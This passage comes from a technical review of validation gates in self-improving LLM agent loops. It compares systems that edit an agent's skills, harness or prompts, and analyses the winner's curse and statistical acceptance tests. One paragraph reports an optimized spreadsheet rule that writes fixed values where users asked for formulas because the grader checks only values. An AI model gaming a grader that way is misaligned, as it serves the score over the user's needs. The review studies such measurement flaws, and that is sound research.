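5. Otherwise the old skill stays. The proposer receives a record of the rejected edits and of how far the score fell, so that it doesn't try them again.

The system goes through the development tasks four times. From the second pass on, the proposer also compares results on 20 tasks under the previous pass's skill and the current one, and writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the document. That advice must also pass the gate. At the end, the system runs the best skill on the audit set.

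The limit on edits keeps the proposer from rewriting the whole document and losing rules that already worked. Without the limit, scores on three benchmarks fell by 1.8 to 4.0 points.

Very few edits survived. The table gives the audit scores for GPT-5.5, which served as both agent and proposer.

| Benchmark | No skill | Human-written skill | SkillOpt | Accepted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 4 |
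| SpreadsheetBench | 41.8 | 72.9 | 80.7 | 4 |
| OfficeQA | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 1 |
| DocVQA | 78.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 3 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.6 | 38.4 | 66.9 | 1 |
| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.8 | 95.5 | 2 |

On OfficeQA, which asks questions about office documents, SkillOpt accepted a single update, and the agent scored 39.0 points higher than it did with no skill. On LiveMathematicianBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about research mathematics, SkillOpt also accepted a single update, and the gain over no skill was 29.3 points. Yang and colleagues describe each gain as the result of one edit, but an update can contain several edits. Both runs also started from a short skill of about 150 tokens, which may have supplied part of the gain. SkillOpt's advantage over a human-written skill was 5.2 points on OfficeQA, where the human-written skill scored 66.9, and 28.5 points on LiveMathematicianBench.

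The mathematics result is less certain than the others. Yang and colleagues tried different batch sizes and edit limits on three of the benchmarks, and on all three the headline score equals the best score from those trials. If they chose the settings by these scores, they used the audit set for selection. On LiveMathematicianBench, the default settings scored 61.3. When Ren, Zhang and colleagues reran SkillOpt with its published code and configuration, they got 54.8. That is 17 points above the score without a skill, little more than half the original gain.

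The accepted rules are mostly sensible general advice. Under the mathematics skill, the agent should prefer the strongest statement it can justify over a weaker one that is also true. Under the OfficeQA skill, it should give exactly the requested rounded value without extra labels. A more questionable rule for spreadsheets has the agent write computed values into the cells even when the user has asked for a formula, because the grader reads only the values. A spreadsheet with fixed numbers no longer updates when the data change, and the selection score cannot reflect this.

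Yang and colleagues call the small number of accepted edits direct evidence that the gate "is doing real work", but a gate that often rejected good edits would also accept few. Branch2Skill's split of OfficeQA, which follows SkillOpt's, has only 24 validation questions. With so few questions, an edit with a true gain of two points would often tie or lose, and SkillOpt rejects ties.

### What the gates turned down

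VACE gives a fuller record of accepted and rejected edits. The system alternates between training an agent's model, Qwen3.5-9B, and revising the agent's harness. After each round of training, a proposer studies the failures and writes one revision. The newly trained model then attempts the validation tasks with both the old harness and the revised one. In the 44 comparisons Qi and colleagues report, the gate accepted 25 revisions and rejected 17 that scored lower and two that tied.

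Some of the rejected revisions were probably bad. One lowered the score on 53 OfficeQA questions from 60.4% to 49.1%, which is six fewer correct answers. But the counts alone don't show that 17 revisions were harmful. If none of the 44 had any effect, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 17 about 28% of the time. Better evidence that some revisions helped comes from a run in which Qi and colleagues changed only the harness. The test score on AutomationBench, a set of business workflows, rose from 50.3% to 61.6%.

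VACE also applies the gate to only half of what it changes, because it keeps every update to the model's weights, even one that lowers the validation score. On OfficeQA, that score peaked at 60.4% and ended at 47.2%.

*CoTrace* filters harness edits in several stages before the gate. A proposer writes two rounds of five candidates. Automatic checks remove duplicates and candidates that crash, and a short trial removes those that break more than one previously solved task. The remaining candidates compete on 50 development tasks, and only the winner is tested on the 102 separate tasks that determine whether it is accepted. Nine of 17 such winners improved the score on those 102 tasks, so winning on the development tasks was weak evidence of improvement on others.

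The complete record of one run shows how close many of these decisions are. The gate accepted three of ten proposed changes to the harness or the model, and the number of solved tasks rose from 78 to 88. Repeated evaluations of an unchanged agent vary by about two tasks. Three rejected changes fell short by two tasks or fewer, and one accepted change won by two. The other six decisions had margins of three to six tasks.

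The ten-task gain didn't carry over well to SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs in public Python projects. The final model and harness fixed 35.0% of them, while the untrained model with its own adopted harness fixed 37.3%. A second run, with reinforcement learning, went from 78 to 90 on the deciding tasks and reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Lite.

Counting rejections can also give credit to the wrong filter. Nakajima ran his repair loop on five random splits of the same 500 questions. It produced 44 candidates:

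| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Failed the static check | 1 |
| Failed on the development questions | 27 |
| Failed on the held-out questions | 2 |
| Promoted | 14 |

Nakajima's table shows that the held-out gate rejected two of the sixteen candidates that reached it, although his abstract says the gate "rejects many overfit candidates". The table also shows that nearly all the rejected candidates were filtered out earlier, by the development questions.

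The final scores on the held-out questions rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four of the five splits. In the other split, the loop promoted six patches and the score went from 78% to 79%, with seven questions newly right and six newly wrong. The score had reached 85% earlier in that run. The rule accepts any patch that doesn't lower the score when it is tested, so the loop could keep adding patches after it had run out of useful ones. Nakajima proposes a higher threshold and a rule for stopping when the gains level off.

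Even the successful patches broke some answers. In one split, a promoted prompt corrected ten answers and broke two. One of the two questions asked how many times the user had worn a new pair of shoes. The prompt told the agent to use the latest value whenever a question concerned updated information, so the agent did that instead of counting. GRASP's rule would have rejected this patch for its two new failures, despite the ten corrections.

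### Runs with the gate removed

Testing whether a gate improves the final system requires running the same loop with and without it, then comparing the results on tasks that neither run used. SkillOpt's published ablations remove one component at a time but don't include a run without the gate. Yang and colleagues compare SkillOpt with methods that have no gate, but those methods also differ from it in other ways.

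Moll and colleagues ran the best test of the gate. Their agents look up patient records and write medical orders in a simulated hospital system, using a library of short skills that the agents themselves propose. On MedAgentBench's separate test tasks, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 40.6% of the time without skills and 88.8% with the full method. Moll and colleagues then removed the gate and applied every proposed edit.

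| Version | Test success |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| Four edits per round, no gate | 63.5% |
| One edit per round, no gate | 40.1% |
| Four candidates per round, gate keeps at most one | 88.8% |

With four proposals per round, the gate raised scores by about 25 points on tasks that played no part in any decision. That version still gained 23 points without a gate. Moll and colleagues conclude that writing skills without validation is no better than having no skills, but this holds only for the version with one edit per round. Even the runs without a gate had some help from validation, because the training procedure goes back to the version with the best validation score at the end of each run.

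Moll and colleagues also added the gate to five other methods for improving agents. All five improved on tasks like those in training, but none improved on unfamiliar types of task. GRASP raised the score on the unfamiliar types from 8.7% without skills to 56.3%. Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to combining the gate with a small library in which the proposer can revise or remove old skills. GRASP achieved less on a second medical benchmark, where GPT-4.1 scored 70.3% with it and 70.5% without skills.

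(The gate's tasks in GRASP are less hidden than the word "held-out" suggests. They come from the development set and exclude only the batch that prompted the current proposals, so the proposer may have seen their traces earlier. This doesn't affect the comparison above, which uses separate test tasks.)

In a second comparison, Qi and colleagues ran VACE's alternation of training and harness revision but adopted every revision. Test scores were 4.6 points lower than with the gate on OfficeQA, which is five questions out of 109, and 7.0 points lower on AutomationBench. They trained one agent per method and evaluated it three times, which shows how much one agent's score varies but not how much training runs differ. A lucky training run could therefore account for at least the OfficeQA difference.

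*MultiEvoSkill* (2026) tested a five-check gate by removing one check at a time. Three checks concern the agent's behaviour, and the other two are structural, testing only whether the edited skill is well formed (for example, whether its steps refer to each other in a circle). Removing any one of the five lowered the scores on all three benchmarks, by 1.5 to 14.7 points. Removing one of the structural checks lowered the score on one benchmark by 6.5 points, so part of a gate's benefit can come from checks that need no task scores.

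With a better proposer, a gate has fewer bad edits to reject. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness-R1* that harness edits by leading models gave unstable gains and sometimes made an agent worse at online shopping. They then trained a small model to write such edits, rewarding it for the change in the agent's results. Its edits raised average success on three benchmarks from 44.3% to 53.6%. This method uses task results to train the proposer instead of filtering its edits afterwards.

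### Evolution without task scores

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence against gating by score. Its system, ELITE, changes a coding agent over ten generations without running the new versions on benchmark tasks. In each generation, a language model reads the parent agent's code, describes seven possible improvements, and implements each in a separate copy of the parent. Scripts discard versions that don't compile, lack a required interface, or change files they shouldn't. The model then compares the remaining versions, decides which of their mechanisms would work together, and writes those into a single new agent. If the new agent passes further tests of its basic operation, it replaces the parent.

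In one generation, for example, one version let the agent read a command's complete output and another reported whether the command had failed. The new agent did both. A gate that picks the best of seven candidates would have discarded one of these improvements, at least for that round.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three runs.

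| | Starting agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task evaluations during evolution | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The first row understates ELITE's result because the two other systems used those 60 tasks to guide their evolution, so their figures are selection scores. ELITE did not run on the tasks until its evolution had finished, so its 85.6% is an audit score. On the two benchmarks that no system had used, the other systems' agents, which had evolved with task scores, were hardly better than the starting agent, while ELITE's agent gained 9.3 and 5.3 points. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was 4.4 points behind the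 Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Pro but again ahead of both systems on the other two benchmarks.

This does not quite test the gates described above, because neither of the other systems uses greedy acceptance. A variant of ELITE comes closer. Ren, Rong and colleagues evaluated the seven versions in each generation on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining them. The final agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark used for selection, which was six points above the normal ELITE. It scored 3.3 points below the normal ELITE on SWE-bench Verified and 7.3 below it on Polyglot. But this was a single run, and the variant always took the best of the seven, even if it was worse than the parent.

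ELITE's starting agent may also have been easy to improve. When Ren, Rong and colleagues later tested the seven versions from the first successful generation of one run, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, against 60.0% for their parent. With so many good proposals, a gate has little to reject. It is more useful when many proposals do harm, as in GRASP. However, ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established agent, running on the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, and the scores on the other two benchmarks rose by 8 and 6 points.

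ELITE still depends on a simpler gate, a set of scripts that check whether a version works. Without them, its average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The scripts reject broken agents but let mediocre ones through. In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined most closely, ELITE accepted five updates, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro fell after two of them. The researchers found these drops only by running the tasks after the evolution had ended.

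## Why the score of an accepted edit overstates its gain

A candidate can score well because its edit is good or because it was lucky on the tasks in the selection set. The gate accepts candidates by score alone, so those it accepts are, on average, luckier than those it rejects. That luck doesn't carry over to new tasks, so the measured gain of an accepted edit is, on average, larger than its true gain, even if no task has leaked. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

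### The noise in one comparison

How much luck a comparison contains depends on the discordant tasks. For task $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The measured gain on $n$ tasks is the average

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

Tasks that both versions solve, or that both fail, add nothing to this sum. If $q$ is the probability that a task is discordant and $\Delta$ is the true gain, the variance of $d_i$ is

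$$v = q - \Delta^2,$$

and the standard error of the measured gain, which is roughly its typical distance from the true gain, is $\sqrt{v/n}$.

In the billing example, 11 of the 50 selection tasks were discordant, so $v$ is about 0.22 and the standard error is 6.6 percentage points. The measured gain was only six points. The other candidate, which fixed three more bugs and broke none, also gained six points, but it had only three discordant tasks, so its standard error is roughly 3.4 points. (Running both versions on the same bugs already removes a lot of noise. If the firm had tested the incumbent on one set of 50 bugs and the candidate on another, the standard error would have been about 10 points.)

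*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured values of $v$ between about 0.03 and 0.2 when a language model rewrote its own instructions. With $v = 0.1$, a sixteenfold increase in tasks, from 16 to 256, reduces the standard error only to a quarter, from 7.9 points to 2.0.

### Choosing among equal candidates

When a gate measures several candidates and accepts the best, noise biases the accepted candidate's score upward. A candidate picked in advance has no such bias from noise, since its measured gain is too low about as often as it is too high.

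Suppose a proposer writes four equally good edits, again with $v = 0.1$. They share part of the noise because each is compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the tasks are unusually hard for the incumbent, all four look better by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The rest of the noise is specific to each edit. Hu and Tang found that this part made up between 44% and 60% of $v$.

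If it is half, the candidate-specific noise on 16 tasks has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05/16}$, or 5.6 points. The highest of four random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear about 5.8 points better than the average of the four even though they are equally good. One task in 16 is worth 6.25 points, so passing one extra task by luck would produce about the same lead.

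| Tasks in the selection set | Standard error of one comparison | Apparent lead of the best of 4 equal candidates | Apparent lead of the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 9.9 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Real candidates differ in quality, and the general formula takes this into account. Hu and Tang give the expected overstatement of the best-scoring candidate as

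$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\Delta}_{\hat{k}} - \Delta_{\hat{k}}\big] = (1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c].$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\hat{k}$ is the candidate with the highest measured gain, $\hat{\Delta}_{\hat{k}}$ is that measured gain, and $\Delta_{\hat{k}}$ is the candidate's true gain.
- $K$ is the number of candidates in the round, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for sixteen).
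- $\sigma_w^2 = s^2 + e_\eta^2$ is the variance of the measured gains within the round, leaving out the noise common to all candidates. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true gains and $e_\eta$ that of the candidate-specific noise.
- $h_w^2 = s^2/\sigma_w^2$ is the share of that variance that comes from real differences.
- $c$ is the error common to all the candidates, and $\mathbb{E}[c]$ is its average.

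The formula assumes that the true gains and the noise are normally distributed. If the candidates are equally good, $s$ and $h_w^2$ are zero and the first term is $e_\eta\kappa_K$, the 5.8 points in the example. If their true gains vary with a standard deviation of 7 points, which is typical of several of Hu and Tang's settings, the winner on 16 tasks leads the average by 9.2 points, of which 5.6 are real and 3.6 are noise. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

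The last term is zero on tasks not used in earlier decisions. It can be negative on a reused set, because an incumbent that won by luck has an inflated score, which every later comparison subtracts. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that this makes later upgrades harder to accept.

Greedy acceptance adds a bias even when there is only one candidate. Suppose an edit lowers the true success rate by 7.9 points and the standard error of the measured change is also 7.9 points. The edit will pass the gate about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain will average about 4 points, which is about 12 points above its true effect. If a larger share of the proposed edits are harmful, a larger share of the accepted edits will be harmful too.

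### Hu and Tang's experiments

Hu and Tang studied loops in which a small language model rewrote its own instruction. They tested two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer needed. In Banking77, it sorts messages from bank customers into 77 types of request, and in GSM8K, it solves grade-school math problems. Each loop started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."

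In each of 20 rounds, the model read its current instruction and four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions. The gate scored them on the same selection set every round and accepted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang set aside 600 audit questions for each task. In some runs, they scored every candidate on these questions, accepted or not, to measure how good the candidates really were.

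Most rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC, where at least three-quarters of the first-round candidates improved on it. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat their incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Larger or newer proposers did little better.

These first runs were exploratory, and the mistakes given to the proposer came from the selection set. For the main study, Hu and Tang took the mistakes from a separate development set of 256 questions and drew new audit questions. They wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the main runs began, but finished the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. The table shows the averages over eight greedy runs for each setting and size of selection set.

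| Setting | Final selection score minus audit score, 16 tasks | 64 tasks | 256 tasks | Audit gain, 16 tasks | Audit gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 selection tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the audit score. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. The fall was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77, where it just missed. (A later check found 12 TREC questions whose text appeared in both the audit set and the pool for the other sets. Removing them did not change the conclusions.)

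The overstatement is the gain in the selection score minus the gain in the audit score. It can differ from the gap between the final scores because the selection set may already be easier or harder than the audit set for the starting instruction. This made little difference on Banking77. Hu and Tang also ran those eight loops with a strict statistical test that accepted no edits, and on average the starting instruction scored the same on the 16 selection tasks as on the audit. Under greedy acceptance, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while the audit score fell by 0.6.

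Hu and Tang checked the formula against the 72 edits that the loops accepted in their first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection set. They adjusted the formula for the gate having accepted these edits and estimated the quality of proposals from the exploratory runs. With 16 tasks, the formula gave an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed value was 9.1. The figures were 3.8 and 3.2 for 64 tasks, and 1.3 and 0.1 for 256 tasks. Despite the close average at 16 tasks, there were large errors in both directions. The formula gave 5.9 points for TREC with the smaller model, where the true figure was 1.9, and 7.0 for Banking77, where it was 12.9. The formula is therefore a good guide to how the winner's curse shrinks with more tasks, but a poor way to correct a single score.

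The final gaps are larger than 9 points because overstatement accumulates as a loop continues to accept edits on the same tasks.

More selection tasks also led to better instructions on TREC, where the audit gain rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. They did not clearly help on GSM8K, and there was no gain to find on Banking77. They also did not make false promotions rarer. With 16 tasks, the gates accepted 69 edits, of which 19 (28%) lowered the audit score. With 256 tasks, they accepted 150, of which 49 (33%) lowered it. However, the harmful edits tended to be milder with 256 tasks. Seventeen of the 150 (11%) lowered the score by 1.8 points or more, compared with 13 of the 69 (19%). Smaller losses are within the audit's noise.

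When real gains are smaller, luck makes up a larger share of the measured gain. One-sentence instructions are easy to improve, and few firms would start from one, so Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs. With 16 tasks, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the audit score changed by only −1.5 and 0.2 points. With 256 tasks, the selection gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points and the audit gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang decided to add the last four of the eight runs in each condition after seeing the results of the first four.

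### GEPA and MIPROv2

Two widely used prompt optimizers select candidates in more complicated ways, but their validation scores have the same bias. *GEPA* (2025) introduced an optimizer, also called GEPA, that uses a language model to read records of a program's runs, work out what went wrong and rewrite the instruction. The open-source library DSPy includes GEPA. According to *GEPA in depth* in DSPy's documentation, the optimizer keeps a population of candidates instead of a single incumbent. It first tests each rewrite on a small batch of training tasks. If the rewrite beats the candidate it came from, GEPA tests it on the full validation set, which serves as the selection set. GEPA chooses which candidates to rewrite from those that are best on at least one validation task, so it can choose a candidate with a mediocre total. At the end, it returns the candidate with the highest validation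 score.

MIPROv2 is a version of the method that Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues developed in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024). A language model first writes a fixed set of instructions, and the full method also collects worked examples to put in the prompt. A statistical model fitted to the scores so far then selects which combination to try next. Hu and Tang used only the instructions and had MIPROv2 choose among 16 of them in 24 trials, each scored on the whole selection set.

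In these experiments, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The table gives averages over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 evaluations when it started from a one-sentence instruction. When it started from strong instructions, it had 2,750 for TREC and 2,000 for Banking77. One evaluation means trying one candidate on one task.

| Optimizer and task | Selection gain, 16 tasks | Audit gain, 16 tasks | Selection gain, 256 tasks | Audit gain, 256 tasks |
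|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, TREC, strong start | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77, strong start | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA improved performance on TREC, but with 16 tasks the gain in the selection score was twice the real gain. When Hu and Tang extended the search to 2,250 evaluations, the selection gain rose to 45.0 points, while the audit gain was 18.5. This doesn't cast doubt on the published results for GEPA, which come from separate test sets.

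The small selection set also didn't lead GEPA to worse instructions. Because each candidate ran on only 16 tasks, GEPA built up a population of 91 candidates in 2,250 evaluations, compared with nine when each ran on 256 tasks. The extra search apparently made up for the poorer measurements. MIPROv2 had the same number of trials in both cases, so the smaller set didn't let it search more. On TREC, its audit gain was twice as large with 256 tasks as with 16. In three of its ten runs with 16 tasks, six to nine instructions tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the original one.

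An edit's score can therefore be overstated even when the edit was a good choice. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a very simple method, in which a language model writes instructions from random examples and the system keeps the one with the best validation score. On GPT-4.1-mini, this matched GEPA's average accuracy with 55% fewer runs, although more elaborate methods kept an advantage on some open-ended and reasoning-heavy tasks. Picking the highest of several noisy scores can be a good way to find an instruction, but it is a mistake to report that score as the result.

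### When the agent itself varies

Agents, which Hu and Tang did not study, add another source of luck. An agent may take dozens of steps on a task and succeed on one attempt but fail on the next, so even an unchanged version produces discordant tasks when it is rerun.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran the same web-browsing agent three times on 180 GitLab tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points. The difference grew to 7.8 points when the agent also kept a memory of lessons from earlier tasks, because chance events early in a run affect which lessons it records and therefore how it handles later tasks. Over the whole benchmark, the memory raised success by an average of 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant over three runs ($p = 0.23$). When the tasks came in random order instead of the usual order, which tends to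 put easier tasks first, the memory lowered success by 4.5 points.

Even on a single math problem, a model's answer can vary between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 problems, with settings that should have made its answers repeatable. It solved nine problems only the first time and six only the second, so 7.5% of the results changed. The main cause was the server processing several requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. Sending requests one at a time reduced the changes to 2%. At a rate of 7.5%, the difference between two runs of the same model on 16 tasks has a standard error of almost seven percentage points.

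Xu and colleagues recommend measuring how much each statistic varies when nothing has been changed, and comparing any claimed improvement with that variation. They were studying models that train on their own answers, but the recommendation applies equally to edits of prompts and harnesses.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* for three optimizers that edit an agent's skill: GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, which compares versions on small batches of tasks. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GPT-6-Luna and worked on terminal tasks, customer service and business workflows. Each selection set had 30 tasks, except the one for terminal tasks, which had nine. Every run started from the same hand-written skill.

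The researchers estimated how likely the agent was to solve each selection task with the original skill. They then simulated each optimizer's acceptance rule on candidates identical to the original and recorded the gain the gate would have shown. A gate that accepts any higher score accepted an identical candidate 24% to 41% of the time. With DeepSeek's model, SkillOpt and GEPA had shown gains of 3 to 17 points on their selection sets. The simulations produced a gain at least as large as the observed one with a probability between 0.56 and 0.94, depending on the run.

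Part of the reason was an unlucky baseline. The original skill had two or three scores on the selection set, and each of those runs measured its gain from the lowest, which makes $\mathbb{E}[c]$ positive in Hu and Tang's formula. SkillAdam's selection gains were even larger, at 20 to 40 points, because they are the sum of the margins of all accepted edits, including lucky wins on small batches.

On separate test tasks, the sixteen optimized skills scored on average 0.1 points higher than the original, but the results varied. With GPT-6-Luna, all three optimizers improved the business workflows by 4 to 6 points on the test tasks, although SkillOpt's and GEPA's selection scores had hardly changed, so a small selection set can also fail to show a real gain. When SkillOpt and GEPA started from a three-word skill instead of the hand-written one, they gained 18 and 19 points on the same benchmark.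 That fits Hu and Tang's finding that the first rewrite of a poor instruction usually provides much of the improvement. The effect of the starting skill also helps explain why Yang and colleagues reported large audit gains for SkillOpt, since they measured those gains relative to having no skill at all, and mostly on shorter tasks.

### Archives of nearly equal prompts

An optimizer that chooses by noisy scores might discard better candidates than the one it returns. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) looked for such losses in the archives of 12 runs by four optimizers, including GEPA. The archives held 152 candidate prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages. Each prompt's score was its accuracy in the language it handled worst.

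Marchenko and Somov tested the candidates on 1,000 examples that the optimizers had not used. On average, the best candidate in an archive scored 2.1 points higher than the prompt that the optimizer had returned. This gap overstates how much better the optimizer could have chosen, because the top scorer among 5 to 17 candidates owes part of its lead to luck on these examples. Marchenko and Somov therefore picked the best candidate on half of the examples and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, repeating this for 200 splits. The difference became −0.1 points, and the confidence interval ruled out an average loss of more than 1.1 points. They describe the candidates in an archive as "practically equivalent".

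In the formula, $h_w^2$ was close to zero. Choosing among these prompts did no harm, but almost all of the winner's lead was luck. This result covers one benchmark and one model, and excludes 40 candidates that too often made the model answer in a format the software couldn't read. The optimizers' validation scores had already ruled those out, so the gates were useful for removing broken prompts, even though the rest differed little in quality.

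In the same study, Marchenko and Somov tested whether the best of a group of prompts gained more than luck alone would produce. They repeatedly resampled the test examples, subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain to simulate the case where no prompt beats the original, and recorded the highest result each time. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points for the group it handled worst, but luck alone would have given 2.7. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, while luck alone would have given 1.4. The MultiNLI gain is therefore probably real, though luck still accounts for part of it.

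### A small audit set

Scoring the first and current versions on tasks that have never influenced a decision removes the bias. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs with 16 selection tasks each, and the true gain averaged 6.2 points. In the table, a positive average error means that a method's estimates of the gain tend to be too high. The typical error is the root mean square, which also counts errors from different runs that cancel out in the average.

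| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection set, corrected for luck | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 audit tasks | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 32 audit tasks | 64 | −0.1 | 7.7 |
| 64 audit tasks | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 audit tasks | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

With 64 audit tasks, the average error disappears and the typical error falls from 15.5 points to 5.7. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop uses on its candidates.

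The method in the second row uses the formula to reduce each accepted edit's lead by the share that is probably luck, which takes no extra evaluations. This works on average but not for individual tasks. It left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points, depending on the model and task, because a loop's own scores don't reveal an error that affects all its candidates equally.

A small audit is less useful if the selection set is already large. With 256 selection tasks, the selection score overstated the gain by only 1.8 points and had a typical error of 4.7 points. An audit on 64 tasks was unbiased, but its typical error was larger, at 6.7 points.

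Even with 16 selection tasks, an error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points reliably would take a few hundred audit tasks, and they recommend publishing the standard error with the audit score. If discordant tasks are as common among the 100 bugs in the billing firm's audit set as in the selection set, the standard error is about 4.7 points. An audit gain of two points could then reflect a true gain of six or a small loss.

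## Statistical tests for a single accept-or-reject decision

An audit measures a loop's total gain after it finishes, but the gate has to decide on each edit during the run, usually from a few dozen tasks. A greedy gate accepts any edit that raises the score. A gate can instead run a statistical test, which calculates how often an edit with no effect would do as well by luck, and accept the edit only if that is rare. Gates with such a test make far fewer false promotions than greedy ones, but it is less clear whether they produce better agents, because the stricter standard also rejects edits that help.

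### The paired sign test

The test uses only the discordant tasks. If the edit makes no difference on average, each discordant task is as likely to favour the candidate as the incumbent, like a coin toss. If the candidate wins $W$ of $M$ discordant tasks, the *p-value* is the chance of getting at least $W$ heads in $M$ tosses:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^M}\sum_{j=W}^{M}\binom{M}{j}.$$

Quinn McNemar described this kind of comparison in 1947, and papers on gates usually call it McNemar's test. A gate at the 5% level accepts the candidate if $p \le 0.05$.

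Neither of the billing firm's candidates passes. The line about running the tests won seven discordant tasks and lost four, and a fair coin would do at least that well 27% of the time. The edit about the error log won three and lost none, which gives $p = 1/8$. A candidate that loses no tasks needs five wins to pass, and one that loses four needs twelve.

A p-value below 0.05 doesn't mean the edit has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose 90 of 100 proposed edits are useless, and the test accepts 5% of the useless edits and 20% of the ten good ones. It would then accept four or five useless edits and two good ones.

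Accepting only a fifth of the good edits is realistic for a small selection set. To detect a true gain $\Delta$ four times out of five at the 5% level, the test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,v}{\Delta^2}$$

tasks, where $v$ is the variance per task from the previous section. With the billing agent's $v$ of 0.22, that is about 380 tasks for a gain of six points, and the firm has 50. A gain of 20 points would need only about 34 tasks, but a gain of two points would need 3,400.

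### PACE

The sign test requires the firm to decide in advance how many tasks to run. If the firm instead checks the p-value after every discordant task and stops as soon as it falls to 0.05, a useless edit has about a 10% chance of passing within the first 18 discordant tasks. This is twice the intended rate, and the chance keeps growing as the firm runs more tasks.

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposed a gate that can check after every task without this problem. It treats the comparison as a gambling game. The gate starts with a wealth $E$ of 1 and, on each discordant task, bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth that the candidate will win. A win multiplies $E$ by $1+\lambda$, and a loss multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. The gate accepts the candidate when $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

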